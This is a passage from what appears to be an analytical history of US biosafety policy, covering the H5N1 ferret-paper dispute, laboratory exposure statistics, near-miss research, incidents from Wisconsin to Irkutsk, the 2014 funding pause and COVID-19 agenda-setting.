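Members of Congress asked questions in hearings and letters, but Congress passed no law. On March 1, 2012, Representative Jim Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin, vice chairman of the House science committee, wrote to President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren. He complained that the government's handling of the papers "appeared ad hoc, delayed, and inadequate", according to Akst's *White House Weighs in on H5N1*. Holdren replied on April 9 that the circumstances were unprecedented. He could also point to the new policy, issued four weeks after Sensenbrenner's letter. Sensenbrenner was still dissatisfied and wrote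 to NIH on April 23, but by then the government had accepted publication.

Sensenbrenner's letter can't have prompted the policy, because officials were already preparing it. The episode led him to complain that the administration had managed the problem badly, and an administration can answer that criticism without a new law.

The episode also involved no clear wrongdoing. Larry Wayne Harris had lied to obtain plague bacteria, while Fouchier had a permit, a research contract and a laboratory that CDC had inspected in February 2011 without finding shortcomings. To punish what Fouchier did, Congress would have had to decide which flu experiments were too dangerous for respectable scientists to perform. A law against publishing the results would probably have met constitutional objections. And because no new attack had prompted an antiterrorism bill, supporters of a statute had no obvious bill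 to attach it to.

American funding rules could also apply abroad, where a statute might not have. Fouchier's laboratory, one of the two involved, was in Rotterdam, where Congress could not easily regulate research, but it depended partly on American money and had to accept the conditions that came with it.

The Dutch government already had binding export controls that covered knowledge as well as goods, so sending controlled information to a foreigner without a license was an offense. Basic research is usually exempt, but in early April 2012 the authorities told Fouchier that the exemption did not apply to his paper. Tu reports that he faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without permission. Fouchier first said he would ignore the requirement, but then applied for a license, which the government granted before the end of the month.

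Export control was therefore a second legal route to controlling the papers, backed by criminal penalties that the NSABB could not impose. It needed no policy window, because the law existed before anyone thought of applying it to flu research. But the Dutch law could delay one author's paper only after the experiments were over. It did not apply to Kawaoka in Wisconsin, and it offered no way to decide which experiments to allow.

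### Was the outcome adequate?

Defenders of the outcome can say that the fear was greater than the danger. Palese and Wang, in *H5N1 influenza viruses*, called for "solid science and not speculation" while newspapers and broadcasters carried demands to destroy the viruses. The WHO's participants thought knowledgeable scientists could work out any details the journals removed, because the methods were not new, and Fouchier and colleagues argued the same. If they were right, withholding the details would have hindered health officials more than it would a capable terrorist.

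Sharing the details only with trusted readers would also have been difficult. Fouchier and colleagues listed 16 countries and territories that needed them, along with vaccine companies and many other laboratories. Tu observes that hundreds of scientists would have qualified, and asks whether such a system would have kept out an insider like Bruce Ivins. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government was supposed either to classify basic research or to leave it open, but the NSABB at first recommended neither.

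These are good arguments for publishing the two papers, but much weaker ones for doing the experiments. If any competent virologist could repeat the work, a review at the publication stage comes too late. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University came to that conclusion, calling publication controls "utterly futile", and wanted this kind of research to stop.

Other critics objected to how the government had reached its decision. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* quotes Michael Osterholm, one of the six NSABB members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, as saying that the board had "kicked the can down the road". According to Tu, a board member also accused NIH of choosing speakers who favored publication. NIH replied that it had designed the agenda to give the revised papers the most rigorous scientific review. Even so, NIH had paid for the research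 and managed the board that reviewed it, which kept most decisions among people who knew and valued the work, much as the NIH Guidelines had done in 1976.

The new rules also left out privately funded research. The government could cover it only through new regulations or legislation, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). The 2012 policy applied only to 15 listed agents, so a dangerous experiment on an unlisted virus fell outside it. The system still relied on scientists to notice when their own work could be misused. The Fink report had recommended teaching them to do so, but Kelle and Dando find that American life scientists still receive no systematic education on the subject.

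On balance, the government dealt reasonably with two papers that already existed, and it moved part of the review to an earlier stage, where it could do more good. It made less progress on whether anyone should create such viruses. The HHS framework addressed that question for only one type of flu. In October 2014, after accidents in government laboratories added to the concern, the White House paused funding for a wider class of these experiments while it reconsidered.

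## Why laboratory exposures without casualties rarely change policy

The ferret papers changed policy even though they described no accident. American laboratories report hundreds of accidents with dangerous pathogens every year, but hardly anyone outside the field hears of them. Each is recorded as an incident, and very few become focusing events. For that to happen, policymakers and the public must find out about the incident and see it as a sign of a problem that the government should solve.

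### How often exposures happen

The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, nine reports of losses and none of thefts. A "release" can be an exposure at work or an escape from primary containment, such as a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet. The program judged that 231 of the releases had exposed somebody. Laboratories gave 945 people health services, such as monitoring or antibiotics, and nobody fell ill.

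Most of these people did not work in high-security research. Laboratories not registered with the program, including hospital and diagnostic laboratories, sent in 190 of the 273 reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people. Typically, a technician handles a patient's sample on an open bench and later learns that it contained a select agent.

Earlier figures are similar, though the categories may differ slightly between years. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives the totals for 2004 to 2010, and SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents* gives those for 2015. Judicial Watch, a conservative advocacy group, posted the official report for 2018.

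| Period | Reports of releases | Reports in which staff became infected or ill |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 639 | 11 |
| 2015 | 199 | 0 |
| 2018 | 193 | 0 |
| 2023 | 215 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 |

According to the select agent program, no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since 2003, and no member of the public has fallen ill from it. That record covers only listed agents. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago, died after being infected with a weakened strain of plague that the select agent rules exempted.

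*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, a literature review by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), counts 309 infected people in 94 published reports. Eight died, three from the meningitis bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites the review's finding that 69.3 percent of the events involved procedural errors by staff. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) extends the period to 2024 and counts 712 human cases, 276 of them in research laboratories.

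These are minimum figures. No list of exposures is complete, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, partly because the underlying case studies depend on laboratories to report their own accidents. The rise from 309 cases to 712 therefore doesn't mean that laboratories became twice as dangerous in three years. Nobody can calculate a reliable worldwide accident rate, because nobody knows how many people do this work or for how many hours.

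### Why incidents stay off the agenda

The most obvious reason is that there is no visible victim. Newspapers have little to report when a worker takes antibiotics for a week and stays healthy. In April 1955, by contrast, some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California manufacturer, contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of seven well-documented accidents, reports 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths, mostly among schoolchildren and their families. The manufacturer's vaccine was off the market before the end of the month, and the incident reshaped vaccine policy.

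Delay is another reason. Laboratories must report a theft, loss or release to the Federal Select Agent Program immediately, but the public usually has to wait for an annual total. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* lists the release date of the 2024 figures as September 10, 2025, about 20 months after an exposure in January 2024. The program published no annual report until June 2016, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016). Congress had been entitled to yearly notice since the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which also restricts what officials may disclose about who holds which pathogen. The restriction is meant to protect security, since a public list of anthrax collections would help a thief, but it also makes it harder for neighbors or reporters to connect a number in a report with a nearby laboratory.

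The program's technical terms can make an incident seem more or less serious than it was. Someone who reads about 273 "releases" may picture pathogens escaping the building, but many of them were needlesticks and splashes. "Loss" suggests a missing vial, but eight of the nine losses in 2024 were due to record-keeping errors, and the laboratory found the material in the other case. Specialists learn to read these terms as routine and may do so even when an incident isn't.

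The institution where the accident happened usually investigates it first. In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, biosafety professional David Gillum notes that American institutions manage their own biosafety programs, typically through local committees. The institutions know the rooms and the staff, but they also have a reputation to protect. This conflict of interest is worse when a government controls the information. Students at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS in 2004, and the mother of one of them died. The review of accidents notes that a joint report by China and WHO left out two students' infections from February of that year, although both students had been in the hospital at the time.

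Exposed workers rarely organize, because they are scattered among hundreds of employers, most never become ill, and a young researcher who complains may damage their career. An accident without human casualties can still change the rules if it hurts people who already know how to lobby. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research campus in England, probably through a damaged drain, and reached nearby cattle farms. No one fell ill, but farmers had to cull 1,578 animals and losses came to about £200 million. The farmers were a distinct group with an obvious grievance, and the country still remembered the much larger epidemic of 2001. Britain afterwards moved inspection of laboratories holding animal pathogens to the Health and Safety Executive.

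Finally, incidents are recorded one at a time but published as an indicator, such as an annual total. Release reports rose by 27 percent between 2023 and 2024. A congressional aide could not tell from the total whether laboratories had become more careless or hospitals had become better at reporting. Kingdon's theory predicts that such a number will go unused until an accident gives somebody a reason to cite it.

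### What people learn from a harmless outcome

A near-miss can even make people less worried. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested this in experiments published in 2008. Business students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors read about a manager who was short of time, skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft kept sending data because the sun happened to be at a favorable angle. In a third, the angle was unfavorable and the mission failed.

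Participants rated a manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a smooth mission, and lower after a failure, even though his decisions were the same each time. They apparently judged him by the result and counted the near-miss as a success.

Another experiment tested whether a near-miss changes what people do next. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned of a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others. Both groups faced the same odds, so the earlier good luck seems to have changed how dangerous a 40 percent risk felt.

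The simulations put no real spacecraft at risk, and no members of Congress took part. Still, the results plausibly explain how a laboratory or its regulator might become comfortable with repeated exposures.

Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later studied when a near-miss makes people more careful. Their experiments, published in 2012, used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, but when the description showed how close the disaster had come, they saw it as one that almost happened and took more precautions.

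The 1995 order for plague bacteria looked to legislators like an attack that almost happened, which helps explain its effect on policy. After a typical laboratory exposure, by contrast, the first public statement is that the staff followed procedure and the public was never at risk. That may be true, but it encourages people to remember the incident as a disaster that did not happen. The nuclear industry described Three Mile Island in much the same way.

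### A loose hose in Wisconsin

In December 2019, a trainee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was watching two experienced researchers take samples from ferrets in an experiment with a laboratory-modified H5N1 virus when the hose supplying clean air to the trainee's respirator hood came off. The accident happened in Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory, which had produced one of the two disputed papers of 2012.

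The trainee went into quarantine, which the university soon ended after deciding that no real exposure had occurred. Nobody fell ill. The NIH Guidelines require potential exposures in this kind of laboratory to be reported immediately, but the university did not tell NIH for about two months. The public learned of the incident in 2023, when the journalist Alison Young described it in a book and a newspaper article.

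The incident easily meets some parts of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, because the hose detached all at once, and rare, because very few laboratories work with such a virus. It also revealed the possibility of future harm, which could have been very great. If the trainee had caught a flu virus that spread easily among people, the first symptoms might have appeared when the trainee was already out in Madison and able to infect others.

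The definable community is harder to identify. Laboratory staff and Madison residents were closest to the danger, but, as with the ferret papers, a pandemic would have threatened almost everyone.

The incident clearly does not meet the criterion of simultaneous knowledge, because the university knew that day, NIH knew within months, and everyone else found out more than three years later. By then the university had a settled account of what had happened, and no one could test whether the trainee had inhaled any virus. Some Wisconsin legislators proposed a ban on gain-of-function research in 2023, but it did not become law. They were also reacting to the dispute over COVID-19, so it is hard to know how much the loose hose influenced them.

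Prompt disclosure might not have made much difference. COVID-19 filled the news within weeks of the accident, and a healthy trainee would have drawn little attention. But early disclosure would at least have let outsiders ask why the quarantine ended so quickly, while the answer could still have affected what the university did.

### Thousands of infections in Lanzhou

The release in Lanzhou, China, caused some of the highest casualties of any laboratory accident, but it was not among the most influential, so casualties are not all that matters. In the summer of 2019, a state-owned factory that made *Brucella* vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant. Bacteria survived in its waste gas and drifted downwind to a veterinary research institute and nearby neighborhoods. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, a disease with fever and joint pain that can last for months.

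The first cases were found at the institute in November, and 181 people there had tested positive by December. A year later, the city's health commission had tested 68,571 people and reported 10,528 cases. The review of accidents calls it the largest and longest recorded outbreak of laboratory origin. The factory lost its license to make the vaccine, but the release had little effect on policy in other countries.

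The Lanzhou release infected thousands of people, which is a problem for the simple rule that exposures fail to change policy because nobody is hurt. But it lacked several other features of a focusing event. No deaths came to light, and at least some of those who tested positive had no symptoms, so the harm was much less visible than one would expect from the number of infections. That number emerged over a year, mostly from officials. Brucellosis seldom passes from person to person, which made it easy for foreign governments to treat the release as China's problem. By the time the count reached five figures, COVID-19 had killed over a million people worldwide.

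The accident also left legislators abroad with no obvious solution to adopt. A factory had used expired disinfectant, and most countries already had rules against that. Anyone citing Lanzhou to argue for restricting gain-of-function research would have had to explain why a vaccine factory was relevant.

Even deaths may not focus attention if the authorities hide the cause. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk after workers removed a clogged filter and did not replace it. Soviet reports acknowledged 66 deaths but blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but President Boris Yeltsin did not admit it until 1992. Casualties make a response more likely, but people also need to learn fairly soon that a laboratory caused them.

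### A death in Irkutsk

The death of a Russian laboratory worker in autumn 2026 had no agreed cause. Darya Shipilova, 28, who worked at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia, died of pneumonia on the night of October 1. The head of a neighboring region wrote that she had died of plague, then edited his post to say only that she might have. The Indian Express' *Pneumonic plague in Russia?* (2026) collects the competing claims, including a report in an independent Russian outlet that she had broken a test tube of plague bacteria. Specialists who spoke to Radio Svoboda doubted that account, as its headline *Версия с разбитой пробиркой маловероятна* ("The broken test tube version is unlikely") indicates.

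Russia's public health agency diagnosed pneumonia of unknown cause in a plague research institute employee who died. It said that tests had found no microorganism connected with her work and that a commission had found no emergency at the institute. Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026) reports that on October 8 the regional governor called the illness community-acquired pneumonia and announced the end of preventive measures.

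Foreign experts thought the official response didn't fit the official explanation. Authorities had isolated about 200 of the lab worker's contacts. "You don't quarantine 200 people for one plague case," the epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo says in Callaway's *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears*. Others asked why Russia had not released a genome sequence, which would identify the pathogen. Young (2026) reported in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* that WHO was also seeking the cause of the pneumonia.

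By the end of October, WHO had asked for details five times, and each time Russian officials had repeated their public statement. UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO* (2026), a Ukrainian agency's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that inspectors had warned the institute about safety deficiencies for years. Such warnings would make an accident more plausible, but they are not evidence that one killed Shipilova. Plague remains unconfirmed, and Russian officials deny it.

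The death attracted far more attention than an ordinary exposure. President Trump said he would raise it with President Putin, and in November the medical journal BMJ published a feature on the history of laboratory leaks. The word "plague" probably drew much of that attention, as it had in 1995. It is too early to judge the effect on policy, since Birkland usually allows two years. But there is no agreed cause, and foreign governments cannot inspect the institute. They could tighten their own rules, but they don't know which failure those rules should prevent.

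### Whether low attention is the right amount

Many biosafety officers would object that these incidents get little political attention because they deserve little. Modern laboratories have several layers of protection so that one failure does no harm. A worker who tears a glove, reports it within minutes and takes antibiotics shows that the system works. If every torn glove led to a hearing, workers might stop reporting them. Broad political reactions have drawbacks too. Gillum writes that the 2025 executive order has already led some researchers to abandon promising work or take it abroad.

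The objection is convincing for most of the reports in the table. The table's four most recent years include 880 reports and one illness. Many select agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, do not spread easily between people, and a laboratory can treat most exposures before symptoms begin.

The same figures are much less reassuring about rare and very large accidents. If nobody falls ill after *n* similar exposures, the true risk per exposure could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For the 231 exposures of 2024, this gives an upper limit of 1.3 percent. That risk might be acceptable with a treatable bacterium that infects only the person exposed, but alarming with a virus that could start a pandemic. Exposures to such viruses are so few that a clean record is almost no evidence of how risky they are. Good results from hospital laboratories can't make up for this,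 because the pathogens and precautions are different.

The reason an exposure turned out to be harmless also matters. A second barrier may have held, which is evidence of a good design, or the worker may simply not have inhaled the virus, which is luck. Annual totals count both cases the same way, so somebody has to investigate the details to tell them apart, preferably somebody who does not work for the institution.

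Reformers already have proposals. Gillum recommends a national system for reporting incidents anonymously, modeled on those in aviation and other hazardous industries. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, go further and propose an independent agency that would collect reports, run a whistleblower hotline and investigate accidents itself. They concede that creating it would be politically difficult. The agency's main purpose would be to learn from small accidents, which are not enough to persuade Congress to create it.

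Most individual exposures reasonably get little public attention, but that is a poor reason to withhold their details from independent investigators. The case for changing policy is strongest for the few laboratories that handle pathogens able to spread widely, because waiting for visible casualties there could mean waiting for an epidemic. One more near-miss at such a laboratory is usually not enough to change policy. The accidents of 2014 had more effect, partly because several came to light within weeks of each other.

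## The laboratory accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In the summer of 2014, three safety failures at CDC and NIH became public within a few weeks. Nobody fell ill, and none of the failures involved gain-of-function research. But in October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome).

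### Anthrax, smallpox and bird flu

The first accident happened while CDC was looking for a faster way to detect anthrax. On June 5 a scientist in its bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight kinds of dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, according to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*. The staff treated the anthrax with acid to kill it and tried to grow a sample to confirm that it was dead. When nothing had grown after 24 hours, they sent extracts to biosafety level 2 laboratories, where people work with fewer precautions. On June 13 a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the test plate.

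CDC offered antibiotics to 81 staff. It later concluded that exposure was very unlikely, because the extracts it had sent out had spent 24 hours in acid, while the sample that grew had spent only ten minutes. But in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, the agency's director, Thomas Frieden, acknowledged serious failings. Senior staff had not approved a written plan for the experiment. The scientists had used a virulent strain when a less dangerous one would have done, and they did not know of published research showing that their method might leave anthrax alive.

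On July 1 workers found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus, decades after the disease was eradicated. Soon afterwards CDC disclosed the third failure. In March its influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a harmless bird flu culture with H5N1 and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. The recipients discovered the contamination in May and told the CDC laboratory, but Frieden did not hear about it until July. The receiving laboratory was a level 3 facility, and CDC found that nobody had been at risk.

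The public heard about these failures at nearly the same time, but they had happened much further apart. The flu shipment was four months old, and the smallpox vials had presumably been in storage for years. The news came out together partly because the anthrax accident made CDC look for other failures. CDC's July 11 report also described live anthrax and botulism bacteria that its laboratories had mistakenly sent out in 2006, and a mislabeled *Brucella* strain discovered in 2009. Frieden told Congress that CDC had corrected such problems one at a time without dealing with the broader pattern. This fits O'Donovan's finding that windows tend to open as experience accumulates, although here some of that experience came from an investigation.

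### A regulator's own accident

The accidents were hard to dismiss because of where they happened. CDC and NIH write the national biosafety manual, and CDC had to report the anthrax accident to the select agent program it helps run. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture investigated. If these agencies could lose track of dangerous pathogens, people could reasonably wonder whether laboratories with less money and expertise might do the same.

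Frieden's statements and actions also kept attention on the accidents. He closed the anthrax laboratory on June 16. At a press conference on July 11 he said the incidents raised "serious and troubling questions", and he stopped biological material from leaving CDC's level 3 and 4 laboratories until the agency had reviewed its procedures. Five days later he told the House subcommittee that the lack of adequate procedures and oversight was "totally unacceptable". He mentioned the low risk but said it excused nothing, so his audience had reason to see the accidents as near disasters.

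Anthrax, smallpox and bird flu were also familiar names. Frieden reminded the subcommittee that somebody had used anthrax as a weapon on Capitol Hill. Any of these features alone might have attracted some attention, and one summer is not enough evidence to rank them.

### Marc Lipsitch and the Cambridge Working Group

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, had begun to doubt the value of gain-of-function experiments around the time of the ferret papers. Virologists had found that a particular mutation crippled a common flu strain when they introduced it in the laboratory. But as that strain evolved in nature, the mutation became an advantage, and a drug-resistant virus carrying it spread around the world. Lipsitch concluded from this that laboratory results could be a misleading guide to which wild viruses were dangerous.

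Earlier in 2014, he and a colleague had used records of infections among laboratory staff to argue that each such experiment carried a small risk of starting a pandemic, and had proposed safer ways to get the same information. Some virologists said the two had misread the records, and Kawaoka replied that his own work had already shown why countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, a magazine history of the dispute, describes this exchange and what followed.

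In July Lipsitch helped gather about 20 people, most of them academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The timing was lucky, because the news from CDC and NIH was still fresh and the government had just dismissed the longest-serving members of the NSABB. One of the dismissed members, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, attended and recalled reporters telephoning during the meeting.

On July 14 the Cambridge Working Group (2014) published a two-paragraph statement citing the smallpox, anthrax and bird flu incidents as a reminder that even the most secure laboratories make mistakes. The group warned that a mistake with a newly created, easily spread virus could start an uncontrollable outbreak. It wanted experiments that create such viruses "curtailed" until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of their risks and benefits. The original signatories included Richard Ebright and Michael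 Osterholm, both critics of how the government had handled the ferret papers. Hundreds of scientists later added their names.

As Kingdon expects of policy entrepreneurs, Lipsitch and his colleagues had prepared their case before the accidents and linked it to them within days. The link was reasonable, because the accidents were evidence that well-trained people in well-equipped laboratories sometimes fail to follow safe procedures. But the accidents did not show how often this happens in the few laboratories that modify flu viruses. The group also wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens occurred more than twice a week. Most of these incidents harm nobody, so that figure is a poor measure of the chance of a pandemic.

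Some participants had hoped to call for a moratorium, while others thought that was too hostile to experiments. The word "curtailed" was vague enough for both groups to accept. Michael Imperiale, a Michigan virologist who had served on the NSABB, signed the statement but opposed a moratorium, as he and a co-author explained in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022). This seems to fit Birkland's suggestion that ambiguity can help a coalition form.

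### Scientists for Science

Many virologists resented the suggestion that their work was unsafe. Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University announced on a podcast that he would start a rival group. The group's statement also attracted hundreds of signatures. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reported that Fouchier and Kawaoka had joined.

The members of Scientists for Science were confident that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely. They argued that this research was already extensively regulated, unlike recombinant DNA work in 1975. They thought the best protection was to run laboratories well and train their staff, "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments that are done." They also doubted that anyone could accurately predict the research's benefits, because useful results are often unexpected and build up over time.

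The two groups agreed on much. Both wanted further discussion with outside experts, and Imperiale signed both statements. In Stanford Medicine's *5 Questions* (2014), David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist in the Cambridge group, accepted that the research was already heavily regulated and said he supported most work on dangerous pathogens. But he wanted scientists planning to create a novel dangerous virus to identify concrete benefits they expected within about a year. Racaniello thought nobody could know where the next good result would come from. If he was right, Relman's test would rule out valuable work. But if nobody can predict which work will be valuable, it is hard to see how any experiment could fail a comparison of risks and benefits.

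In one respect, Scientists for Science had the better diagnosis of the accidents. CDC's problem was bad laboratory practice, and a ban on certain flu experiments would not have prevented any of the three failures. But it was difficult to ask the public to trust existing safeguards in July 2014.

### The August memorandum

The White House responded to the accidents twice, first with a memorandum to federal agencies that it has dated both August 18 and August 19. The National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy urged every federal laboratory that handled infectious agents to hold a "Safety Stand-Down", in which senior staff would review safety practices and everyone would check what was in the freezers. The White House asked outside laboratories with federal funding to do the same voluntarily. In *Ensuring Biosafety and Biosecurity in U.S. Laboratories* (2014),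 it also announced two longer reviews, one by a federal committee and the other by outside experts.

Eleven departments and agencies took part in the search, checking more than 4,000 facilities and 40 million samples, according to the White House's *Enhancing Biosafety and Biosecurity in the United States*. They found 27 cases of select agents in places that were not registered to hold them, but no sign that anyone had been exposed. Seema Lakdawala, then a junior researcher at NIH, told Undark that she and her colleagues spent about a month going through hundreds of thousands of flu samples.

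The memorandum dealt directly with forgotten vials and poor procedures. It had nothing to do with whether scientists should make viruses more dangerous.

### The October pause

The government's second response came on October 17, when it announced that it would release no new money for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) sets out the terms. Scientists could still study natural viruses if they did not expect to enhance them. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

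Officials stopped work that met the definition under existing contracts, but only asked for a voluntary pause under existing grants. They also encouraged researchers without federal money to pause such work. In a Q&A for scientists, HHS explained that the year's accidents in federal laboratories had led the government to reassess the risks and benefits of this research. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also cites the continuing debate over the H5N1 studies as a cause.

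The government had adopted much of the Cambridge group's approach, including a halt until an assessment was complete, but this does not prove that the group persuaded the White House. Officials had been arguing about these experiments since 2011, and HHS already had a framework for reviewing some of them. A pause was also easy to choose because the government could impose it through existing funding powers without first deciding whether the experiments were worthwhile. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that Lipsitch called the decision "really excellent news" and that it surprised many researchers.

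Seven of the 18 projects that NIH had identified later received exemptions. Undark reports that agencies also held up many influenza projects, including some they later judged low-risk. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, had to pause all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu. He suspected that reviewers had mistaken it for dangerous research.

### From a one-year pause to the 2017 framework

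The government planned to finish its review in less than a year. The NSABB would spend about six months on its recommendations, including a conference at the National Academies, and officials would then need three months to write a policy. The board began work in October 2014 (NSABB, 2014) but did not publish its final recommendations until May 2016.

Meanwhile, NIH commissioned an independent study of the risks and benefits. The Cambridge group had asked for a quantitative assessment, but records of laboratory accidents were too incomplete to support a precise one. The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers therefore doubted that any assessment could settle the matter. Others replied that engineers and regulators in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data. That is a fair reason to make an estimate, but the estimate would still be too imprecise to decide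 a close case.

The disagreement over benefits has continued. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found broad agreement that scientists had learned about pathogens from this research. But the eight experts GAO asked were evenly split on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

The NSABB's main contribution in 2016 was to narrow the problem to "gain-of-function research of concern", a small subset of experiments that might create a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It proposed extra oversight for this subset, separating the experiments that had frightened people from the much larger body of ordinary virology that also changes what a virus can do.

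In January 2017 the White House asked agencies to set up reviews for research expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. HHS issued its framework that December, which allowed the pause to end after more than three years. Under the framework, a group of department-level officials would weigh the risks and benefits of a proposal before HHS funded it. The Congressional Research Service found that HHS was the only agency to adopt such a review. Like HHS's 2013 rules for H5N1, the framework was meant to prevent researchers from building a pandemic virus that would probably never arise naturally. Epstein criticizes the 2024 policy for dropping that principle.

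### Four projects

By July 2025, NIH had sent only four projects through the HHS review. Three became acceptable for funding after changes to their plans or the removal of some experiments, and HHS did not fund the fourth. According to HHS, the 2014 pause had already covered two of the four, so only two other projects had reached the review in more than seven years.

This small number has several possible explanations. Imperiale estimates that only a handful of American laboratories do this kind of research, which would explain why officials referred so few proposals. Scientists may also avoid the review. An NIH committee screens proposals first, and applicants can remove the risky part at that stage, so the framework could have prevented experiments that are not in the count. Finally, officials may have overlooked proposals they should have referred, which is the least reassuring explanation.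 In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms for identifying such proposals, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

The review could also be slow. An anonymous scientist told Undark about a proposal to study mutations in a weakened form of the virus that causes COVID-19. The team applied in February 2022 and learned in July 2024 that the review committee had rejected the proposal, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long. This is probably the unfunded project on the official list. The team said it was not trying to make the virus more dangerous. Imperiale said he would need more information to judge the risk, but he thought the process had taken too long.

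### Whether the government addressed the problem it had found

The accidents revealed that staff at leading laboratories had moved pathogens without making sure they were dead, lost track of what they had stored, and failed to report bad news to their superiors. The funding pause addressed none of these failures, and a CDC scientist could have repeated the anthrax mistake without violating its terms.

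Supporters of the pause can answer that a government does not have to wait for the worst kind of accident before trying to prevent it. This was a good reason to review gain-of-function experiments in 2014, but it was already a good reason in 2012. The accidents added only modest evidence to the case and had much more effect on when the decision was made.

The government responded to the problem it had found. Besides the August search, CDC promised to put one office in charge of laboratory safety, appoint outside advisers and require proof that samples were dead before they left containment. GAO made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over about a decade, and agencies had carried out all but nine by December 2025. These improvements attracted much less public debate than the funding pause, which initially affected 18 projects.

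One recommendation still outstanding was for a single federal body to evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government. Such a body might have noticed the pattern at CDC before 2014, since CDC had already sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006.

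## COVID-19: an event whose cause is disputed

COVID-19 has killed far more people than all the other events in this history combined, but governments and scientists still disagree about how it began. In contrast, people mostly agreed on what had happened in the accidents of 2014. CDC's director described the mistakes to Congress himself, and people argued about what those mistakes implied for other laboratories.

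The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 matters for policy because people choose solutions to fit causes. Political scientists use the term causal attribution for settling on what, or who, caused a harm. Limits on virology would not have prevented the pandemic if the virus reached people from animals on sale in Wuhan, and closing the animal markets would not have prevented it if the virus escaped from a laboratory in the same city.

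### An enormous event that fits the definition badly

DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, tested the pandemic against Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They first measured attention by counting mentions of COVID-19, SARS, bird flu, swine flu and Ebola in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say on the floor, and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of the New York Times. The counts covered each of the 103 quarters from the start of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. The researchers compared them with the number of human cases WHO had reported, treating the large Ebola epidemic of 2014 separately from smaller outbreaks.

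They used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that are usually low but sometimes jump. In its usual form, the model is:

log(expected mentions) = *a* + *b*₁*z*₁ + … + *b*₆*z*₆

Each *z* is the number of cases in one outbreak, measured in standard deviations from that outbreak's average, and each *b* measures how strongly attention rises with those cases. One standard deviation was about 1.7 million cases for COVID-19 but only about eight for bird flu.

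COVID-19 had the largest coefficient in both models, 0.706 for Congress and 3.394 for the newspaper. The paper reports these as increases of almost 70 percent and more than 300 percent for each standard deviation. However, a coefficient in this kind of model normally describes a change in the logarithm of the expected number of mentions, so 0.706 would mean that mentions roughly doubled, and 3.394 that they rose about thirtyfold. The paper also cautions that its COVID-19 data cover only nine months. The finding that COVID-19 drew more attention than the earlier outbreaks is therefore much more reliable than any particular percentage.

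Only eight extra bird flu cases went with a clear rise in mentions in Congress, so members were evidently not responding to the number of sick people. They were probably worried about what the virus might become, as they were again in 2012.

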